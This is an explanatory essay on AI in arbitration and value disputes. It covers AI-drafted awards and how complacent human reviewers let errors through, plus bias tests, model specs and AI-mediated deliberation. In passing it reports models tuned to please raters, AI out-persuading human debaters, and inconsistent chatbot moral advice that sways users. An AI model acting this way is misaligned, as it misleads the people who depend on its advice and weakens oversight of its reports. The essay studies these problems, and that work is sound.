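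Arbitrators could instead record a provisional decision, with their main reasons, before seeing the AI's draft. If an arbitrator's provisional decisions often differ from the AI's drafts but the final awards always match the drafts, the organization should ask why. The arbitrator may have a good explanation, such as a document they had missed. This method would not work if the arbitrator secretly asked another model for the provisional decision.

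### What a valid award needs besides accuracy

Even if a model always reached the right result, an award made with it would be valid only if the parties had consented to the procedure. The Quebec court compared the procedure the parties had agreed to with the one the arbitrator followed. Parties who choose the AAA's system have agreed that AI will draft the award, whereas Osman and ARIHQ had not. The same use of AI could therefore be a breach in one arbitration but not in another. Consent may not excuse everything, though, because the court was also concerned about public confidence in arbitration.

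Each side also needs a fair chance to present its case and answer the other side's. Suppose the AI drafts a decision in the extension dispute that relies on a clause neither the builder nor the client mentioned. Even if the draft is right about the clause, the arbitrator should ask both of them about it before signing, because they never see the draft and so can't raise the issue themselves.

Arbitrators should write their own reasons, partly because doing so helps test the decision. The court cited an earlier ruling that people often discover a decision is wrong only when they try to give reasons for it. An arbitrator who starts with a finished draft can miss the error. A model can write a plausible argument for either party, so a well-written draft is weak evidence that its conclusion is right.

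Finally, someone has to be responsible for the result. The AAA makes the human arbitrator responsible for finding and correcting the AI's mistakes. Arbitrators depend on their reputations for future work, so they have a reason to read carefully. But holding arbitrators responsible won't prevent many mistakes if they have too little time to find them.

### When reviewers become less careful

A simple example, with invented numbers, shows how much depends on the reviewer. Suppose 5% of the AI's drafts reach the wrong result and arbitrators catch 60% of those errors. Out of 1,000 drafts, 50 are wrong, arbitrators correct 30, and 20 wrong awards remain. The error rate is therefore 2%:

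share of awards wrong = share of drafts wrong × (1 − share of errors caught)

The table shows what happens as arbitrators grow less careful, and then what happens if the AI also improves.

| Errors caught by arbitrators | Wrong drafts per 1,000 | Errors corrected | Wrong awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 40% | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 20% | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 20%, with a better AI | 25 | 5 | 20 |

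In the last row, the AI makes half as many errors, but the parties are no better off than with the original AI and careful arbitrators. This could easily happen, because people have less reason to check drafts that are nearly always right. If 5% of drafts were wrong, an arbitrator who handles ten cases a year would see a wrong one about once every two years, or once every four years with the better AI. In *AI Arbitration*, Gorer (2026) worries that arbitrators could turn from independent decision-makers into reviewers who tend to accept what the machine produces.

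Arbitrators can also introduce errors into correct drafts. If they catch 60% of the errors but wrongly change the result in 1% of the 950 correct drafts, they add nine or ten wrong awards, which raises the error rate to nearly 3%. If they wrongly change a little over 3% of the correct drafts, their review adds as many errors as it removes.

Whether the AI reduces errors depends on how often arbitrators are wrong without it. If they get 3% of cases wrong on their own, the original AI lowers the error rate when they catch 60% of its errors and raises it when they catch only 20%. The AAA's claimed savings are in time and money, so they don't show whether the AI reduces errors.

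An organization could measure how careful its arbitrators are by planting mistakes in practice drafts, such as a wrong delivery date, and counting how many they find. It could also have a second arbitrator decide a sample of cases without seeing the AI's work. Both checks take time, as does recording a provisional decision. This is a basic difficulty with the system, because much of the time it saves comes from work the arbitrator no longer does, and some of that work would have revealed the AI's mistakes.

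Cheaper arbitration could help people who now get no ruling. Akin's *International Arbitration* notes that high costs can make people abandon a claim or accept a poor settlement. For them, an award with a small risk of error may be much better than none.

### Removing the human arbitrator

Some people want to go further and remove the human reviewer. *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025) presents Arbitrus, a system that handles an arbitration from start to finish. Gandall and McLaren run the company behind it. The paper claims that Arbitrus performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of resolving a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000.

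They tested it on 100 hypothetical cases and reported no hallucinations, no incomplete responses and two ungrounded sources. These results are weak evidence of whether the right party won. Finding no hallucinations in 100 cases is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

The savings are also smaller for small disputes. In a footnote, Gandall and colleagues estimate that an efficient human arbitrator would charge $10,500 for a case worth less than $75,000, and that Arbitrus could do it for half that. The builder and client are arguing over at most $4,000, so even the lower price would exceed the amount in dispute.

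Gandall and colleagues rely on the Federal Arbitration Act, the 1925 US law that requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements. They argue that if both parties agree in writing to let a machine decide, courts should respect the agreement. The law professor Amy Schmitz told Bloomberg Government that the law favours enforcing agreements as written, but she doubted that courts would enforce an award that no human had approved.

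Gandall and colleagues are more cautious about Kieffaber's earlier idea of a system that would tell people in advance whether an action was legal and later rule the same way. Arbitrus doesn't do this, because a private ruling for one party might count as bias under the Act. The AAA's simulator comes closer by showing one party how an arbitrator might decide, but its answer isn't binding.

### Rules in California and the European Union

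The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 574* (2026), which the governor approved on 30 September, adds a section to the state's arbitration rules. An earlier version, which the Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* reproduces, would have barred arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI. According to Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026), a version from early 2026 would have kept the AAA's AI arbitrator out of California-based cases.

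A ban on delegating decisions to AI was still in the bill shortly before it became law, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026). How such a ban affects the AAA's system depends on whether drafting an award for a human to revise counts as deciding the case. Horton expects a state ban on all AI use in arbitration to face challenges under federal law.

The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it helps a court interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, or if arbitrators use it in a similar way. Developers of such systems must manage risks, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Those overseers must be able to stay alert to the danger of relying too much on a system's output.

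These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The same amendments leave AI used in the administration of justice outside the supervision of the EU's central AI Office, as AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* explains, so national authorities will have to enforce the rules.

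## Using AI in disputes about values

A city is considering raising its minimum wage from $12 an hour to $15. Two residents argue about it, and one of them asks a chatbot who is right. Part of their argument is about how many people would lose their jobs. Suppose 10,000 people in the city earn the minimum wage, each works 1,500 hours a year, and the best estimate is that 300 of them would lose their jobs. The other 9,700 would each earn $4,500 more a year, or about $44 million in total. The 300 would each lose $18,000, or $5.4 million in total. (These sums leave out the employers and customers who would pay for the raise.)

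A capable model can help a lot with this part by finding studies of similar cities, identifying which ones left out cuts in hours, and explaining how uncertain the estimate of job losses is. The estimate matters because if 2,000 people lost their jobs, the workers' gains and losses would both be $36 million. If the residents disagree only because one expects 300 job losses and the other expects 2,000, their dispute is factual, and evidence could end it.

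But they may both accept the figure of 300 and still disagree. One thinks the raise is worthwhile because low-paid workers would gain about eight times as much as they lost. The other thinks a city shouldn't put some people out of work to give others a raise, whatever the totals. They can use a model to generate questions that test both views, such as whether the first resident would consider any number of lost jobs too many, and whether the second objects to safety rules, which also put some people out of work. Either may reconsider, but if neither does, more labour statistics won't settle the dispute.

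### What a ruling could mean

Philosophers disagree about whether there are moral truths. If there are, one resident may be mistaken about the rest of the dispute, and a model's ruling on it could be correct in the same way as a ruling about rainfall. A very capable system might find the truth more reliably than people do, because it has no job at stake and can compare its answer with hundreds of similar cases. But the resident it ruled against would have no way to check whether the ruling was correct.

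If there are no moral truths, an AI system can't settle a dispute by reporting one. On some views of this kind, what people ought to do depends on what they would value if they knew all the facts and had thought carefully. A system could try to predict that for each resident, but if the predictions differed, they wouldn't give the city a single answer.

The philosopher John Rawls argued that reasonable people will keep disagreeing about such questions even when they think carefully, partly because their different lives lead them to weigh the same considerations differently. He could be right whether or not moral truths exist. If he is, a ruling would be a decision about what the city will do, and its authority would come from a vote or another procedure that both residents accept.

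A model could still help by suggesting options. The second resident might accept the raise if the city also compensated people who lost their jobs. Replacing their wages for a year would cost $5.4 million, about an eighth of what the other workers would gain. A proposal like this is useful on all three views, and the residents can judge it for themselves.

### The case that AI could do philosophy well

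In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful about finding the right answers. The blogger wrote this personal guest post as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organization. Bentham's Bulldog estimates about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks AIs would likely at least get closer to those answers than people do.

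One argument that AI could become good at philosophy is that people already know things they can't verify, such as that stars beyond the edge of the visible universe still exist. People can do some philosophy even though evolution didn't select them for it. Developers could aim for that ability directly, so AI should be able to do better. Philosophy also needs few experiments, so progress could be fast once many capable AIs can work on it.

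Bentham's Bulldog describes two plans for producing AIs that reason about philosophy better than humans do. In one, the "escalating ladder", human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, and developers use the grades to produce AIs that reason slightly better than the graders. Those AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan works only if graders can recognize philosophical reasoning that is better than their own.

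The other plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is for developers to build several superintelligent AIs that reason in different ways. Some might rely more on intuitions about particular cases, for example, and others on simple theories. The developers would test them on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts and mathematics, then put the moral questions to whichever did best.

### Why the plans might fail

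One Forethought reader asked why anyone should believe that recognizing good philosophy is easier than producing it. In mathematics, checking a proof is often much easier than finding one. A philosopher grading an argument about the minimum wage has no comparable way to check it, and may favor reasoning that leads to a familiar conclusion. Errors could also accumulate over time. If each generation of AI had a 95% chance of grading the next one soundly, there would be only about a 60% chance of ten sound gradings in a row.

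Bentham's Bulldog admits that better reasoning might not lead everyone to the same conclusions. A utilitarian judges acts by their results, while a follower of Immanuel Kant thinks some acts are wrong even when the results are good. The best possible version of each might reason equally well and still disagree.

Shulman's plan assumes that a method that works on checkable questions will also work on questions that can't be checked. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* provides some discouraging evidence about this. The researchers measured how different system prompts affected models' accuracy at forecasting events and judging academic papers. Prompts that helped with one task were no more likely than others to help with the other. Training a model to do better on one measure of truth-seeking was also useless or harmful on another about half the time. The researchers call the work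 preliminary, and their models were far weaker than the ones Shulman has in mind. Still, both tasks have outcomes to check answers against, so moving from either of them to ethics would probably be harder than moving between them.

Bentham's Bulldog expects AIs trained on human writing to pick up sound intuitions from it, such as that pointless pain is bad. But a model trained only on books from 1700 would also have picked up many of their authors' views about slavery, and readers of the time might have found it wise. Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting conclusions that several different models reach, but several models trained on those books would also have agreed with one another, so their agreement would not have exposed the error.

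Another reader predicted that a superintelligent AI will deny that there are moral truths, and that philosophers like the author will refuse to believe it. People could easily disbelieve an AI in ordinary disputes too. They are often surer that a particular act is wrong than they could be that any model judges right and wrong reliably, so if a model disagreed with them, they could reasonably conclude that it had made a mistake.

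The case for using AI in philosophy is more convincing where people can check its work. A model might find a hidden assumption or a counterexample that every philosopher has missed, and a reader could then see that it was right. A verdict without reasons from the same model would deserve much less trust.

### Taking a moral answer on trust

Someone who stops eating meat only because a friend said it was wrong, and who can't say why, seems to be missing something, even if the friend is right. The philosopher Alison Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that they lack understanding. They can't explain the judgement, apply it to a new case such as eating oysters, or act for the reasons that make the act right. Someone who stops picking a mushroom because an expert said it was poisonous also lacks understanding, but is sensible to trust the expert, because the aim is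 only to avoid being poisoned.

David Enoch replies in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that other people's interests can matter more than one's own understanding. He imagines someone who tends to support their country's wars at first and regret it later, and whose friend tends to judge those wars correctly from the start. When the next war comes, this person would do better to follow the friend. If they relied on their own judgement, they would take a greater risk of supporting the killing of innocent people, just to have reached the decision themselves.

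Enoch's reply is convincing when the stakes for others are high and there is good evidence that the adviser is reliable. In this example, the evidence is that the person repeatedly came round to the friend's view. This evidence is weaker with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI can be more persuasive than expert human debaters, so people who come round to a model's view may have discovered that it was right or may simply have been persuaded. A similar problem arises when people defer to AI about facts, but an outside test can often show which of these happened.

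Deferring to an AI can also settle a question for one person without settling the dispute. If the first resident adopts the chatbot's view of the minimum wage and the second doesn't, they still disagree, and the first may be less able to explain why.

Hills's objection applies less when a model's answer includes reasons, because a person who follows and accepts them is no longer just deferring. They can test their understanding by explaining the conclusion in their own words and applying it to a case the answer didn't cover.

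### How people rate AI's moral advice

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. In the study, 900 Americans rated advice on 50 dilemmas from the column. On average, they rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

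In an earlier experiment, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni and colleagues showed people pairs of moral judgements, one written by a person and one by GPT-4. Without knowing the sources, participants generally preferred GPT-4's. After learning that a computer had written one judgement in each pair, they identified which one more often than chance would predict.

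These results show that AI advice seems good to readers, but they can't show whether those readers are right, because the dilemmas have no answer key and developers train models to write what raters like. A column also has to entertain readers, which may have lowered Appiah's scores.

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked an early version of ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. People who read one of these answers tended to move towards it, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and most thought they would have made the same judgement without it. Newer models are probably more consistent, but a consistent model would push everyone towards the same answer.

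### When a model chooses what a word means

Some value disputes are easy to miss because they are about what a word means. Suppose a city council has promised that every job will pay "a fair wage", and a council member asks a chatbot how much that is. A fair wage could mean enough to live on, what similar workers earn elsewhere, or what the work is worth to the employer. These might come to $17, $14 and $12 an hour. If the chatbot just answers "$17", it has taken a side by choosing the first meaning, and the council member may not realize that the meaning is disputed.

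Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, call this *ambiguity collapse*. It happens when a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the discussion in which people would normally decide what the term should mean. Their definition also covers vague terms. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen for library books that depicted "sex acts", which it had to remove. A yes or no from a chatbot hides the fact that the Bible is a borderline case.

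People who get a ready-made definition of a disputed word from a model may never work out what they think, and the company that trained the model gains influence over what the word means. If many people use the same few models, other meanings may gradually disappear. An open-ended term can also hold a group together. A union and a church might both campaign for "a fair wage" without agreeing on what it is, and a model's answer of $17 could split them. That isn't always a loss, since the council will eventually have to vote on a number.

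People and institutions also constantly choose between meanings. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think AI is different because it does so for huge numbers of people at once, in a confident tone, and usually with no one to appeal to. They accept that a model often has to pick a meaning to be useful. They argue mostly from examples and don't measure how often the harms occur, so their paper is more useful for recognizing the harms than for judging how much to worry about them.

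Gur-Arieh and colleagues also discuss a study in which a panel of models applied the written principles that Anthropic uses in training. In 85% of scenarios, the models disagreed about what would benefit humanity. The researchers who ran the study treated this as inconsistency and looked for ways to reduce it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that reasonable people disagree about such cases too, and that unanimity among the models would have been more worrying because it would have hidden this disagreement.

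One proposed remedy is for a content moderation system to judge each post against several paraphrases of the same policy and send the post to human reviewers if the verdicts differ. More simply, users can ask the AI for the main meanings of a disputed word and what would follow from each. The council member would then get three figures with a reason for each, and the council could debate which to adopt.

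### Helping a group write its own statement

A model can mediate a dispute without deciding which side is right. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment, by a team at Google DeepMind. The team named its system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who studied how free and equal discussion can lead people to agree.

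Each member of a small group first writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose the best ones. The members criticize the winning draft, the system writes revised versions in response, and the members choose between them.

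The voting rule favours drafts that are broadly acceptable. Here is an invented example with five members and three drafts:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | A | B | C |
| Two | C | B | A |
| One | B | A | C |

Only one member ranks Draft B first, but three of the five prefer it to A and three prefer it to C, so B wins. Counting only first choices would have produced a tie between A and C, the drafts that divide the group most.

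The experiments had 5,734 participants in total. Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and they rated the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average after the process. The statements that did well reflected the majority's view but also included points from the minority. Tessler and colleagues got similar results in an online citizens' assembly whose members were chosen to represent the British public.

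A preference of 56% to 44% is modest, and the human mediators in that comparison were other participants, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional. Agreement with a statement can also be shallow. Both residents might endorse "The city should raise low pay while protecting jobs", which leaves open whether to raise the minimum wage. A group can check for this by asking each member what the statement would lead the city to do, because different answers would mean they still have a dispute.

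The Habermas Machine also doesn't check facts. If everyone in a group wrongly believed the raise would eliminate 2,000 jobs, they could agree on a statement based on that mistake. It would be better to settle the factual part of a dispute first and use mediation for the rest.

Since then, AI has helped with much larger consultations. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed about 4,000 ideas for the area's future and voted on one another's. AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit helped sort and summarize the results. More than half of the ideas won broad agreement, which is encouraging, but people chose whether to take part, and ideas that nearly everyone likes may not be the ones a city needs help with. Participants also didn't have to divide up a fixed budget.

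Mediation leaves the decision with the people involved, but the mediator still has some power because it selects which points go in the first draft and which criticisms to act on. Participants can check whether a draft includes their points, though, which is easier than checking whether a moral verdict is correct.

### Testing whether a model is even-handed

Both sides of a dispute need to know that a model isn't biased against them, whether it rules on the dispute or mediates it. AI companies have begun to test for this bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair are for much the same thing from opposite political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A language model grades whether the two answers are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. A model that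 wrote three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The comparison wasn't quite equal, because Claude had a system prompt telling it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Letting Claude reason for longer didn't significantly improve its score. Anthropic's newer models scored about the same in April 2026, at 95% and 96%, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026).

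Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. Anthropic checked a sample of the grades with GPT-5, which agreed 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85% of the time. Models may agree more because they grade more carefully or because they have learned the same idea of fairness. Their ideas of fairness sometimes differed, though. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

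OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, each phrased in five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Two older models, GPT-4o and o3, had worst-case scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and OpenAI says its GPT-5 models score about 30% lower. Emotional questions produced the most bias, especially strongly liberal ones.

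OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show any sign of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political replies could be much higher. If one reply in a hundred is political, for example, up to 1% of political replies could be biased.

Both tests can catch a model that treats one side worse than the other, but they can't show that its answers are true. If the evidence clearly favours the estimate of 300 lost jobs, an honest essay for the 2,000 figure should be weaker than one for the 300 figure. A grader who wants equally strong evidence on both sides may still mark the model down for that difference. Anthropic notes that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

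### The rules companies write

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI rejects the idea that a smart enough model could work out the right behaviour by itself: "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" on ethics and values. It also doesn't want its models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

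The Spec instead ranks instructions. OpenAI sets the limits, developers building on the model can give instructions within them, and users can give instructions within both. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganized the document around five values: following what people really intend, limiting harm, being truthful and open, supporting people's own choices, and acting with care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model may take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. OpenAI admits that its models don't fully follow the Spec yet.

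*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI says the model can point out something a user may have overlooked, but shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would decide after more thought as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI has therefore ruled out one of the more ambitious ways to settle a value dispute, in which a model predicts what both sides would believe after careful thought and acts on that prediction.

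Mowshowitz points out that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. The minimum wage is a difficult case because minimizing harm could mean protecting the 300 jobs or raising the pay of the other 9,700 workers.

Objectivity is also only a default, which a user can override with an explicit instruction. That is reasonable for someone who wants help with a campaign speech, but it means that either resident could tell the model to argue for one side and show the other resident only the reply. OpenAI promises not to use hidden instructions to make ChatGPT less objective, but that promise doesn't cover products that other developers build on its models. Anthropic also lets developers set Claude up to reflect their own values.

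Companies decide what goes into these documents. Anyone who works at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and a group of staff from across the company approves the final version. OpenAI also collects public comments, but the public has no vote. Anthropic writes an equivalent document, called a constitution, and uses it to train its models (*Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic, 2026). Kembery, Lambert and colleagues found little independent guidance on how to write such documents (*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, 2026). Publishing these documents is still an improvement, because people can see the rules and argue against any they disagree with.

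### A government order to be neutral

In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. In December 2025 the White House budget office (OMB) issued a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, that sets out two requirements. "Truth-seeking" means that models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and that developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

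Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies, according to GovExec (2025). The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that companies seeking federal contracts have to measure and disclose political bias in their models. They therefore have a commercial reason to publish good scores. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic released its test while the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI".

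The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argues that the order will promote censorship because companies must satisfy the government's definitions of truth-seeking and neutrality to win contracts. The danger is greatest where a definition is loose, as with "ideological dogmas". An agency can check whether a model gave the right date for a battle, but deciding which views are dogmas requires a political judgement.

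Two of the order's examples show the difference. In one, a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. Anyone can test for that by sending the same request about different groups. In the other, a model's answer was that a user shouldn't "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse (Federal Register (2025)). Nearly everyone would disagree with that answer, but on moral grounds. To call it biased, the government has to rely on its own moral view that preventing a nuclear war matters more.

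### Why neutrality needs a standard

A model can be neutral about the minimum wage only relative to some range of options. If the options are $12 and $15, then $13.50 looks like a compromise. Adding $20 makes $15 look moderate, while adding abolition of the minimum wage instead makes $12 look moderate. Whichever range the model uses, some views will look more extreme than others.

The AI also has to decide how much attention to give each view. It could give both sides equal space, follow public opinion, or follow the experts, and any of these could reasonably be called neutral. Suppose 70% of residents support the raise, while most economists who have studied the city expect few job losses but have no shared view on whether the raise is fair. Opponents would get half the answer if both sides had equal space, and 30% if the AI followed public opinion. If it followed the experts, it would treat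 the number of lost jobs as nearly settled and the question of fairness as open.

Grading an AI's neutrality also requires a standard. OpenAI's test penalizes one-sided coverage only where there are several "legitimate" viewpoints, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that political traditions disagree about which viewpoints are legitimate. Declining to give an opinion isn't fully neutral either, because it favours the view that individuals should decide such questions.

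Two people in a dispute can apply a more modest standard themselves. Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's view in terms that side would recognize and support. The two residents could ask for a summary of both positions, and each could correct the description of their own view before either reads the model's opinion on the merits. They could also agree beforehand on the options it should consider. If the second resident objects that the summary presents a principle about people's jobs as an arithmetic mistake, the model should rewrite it before they continue.
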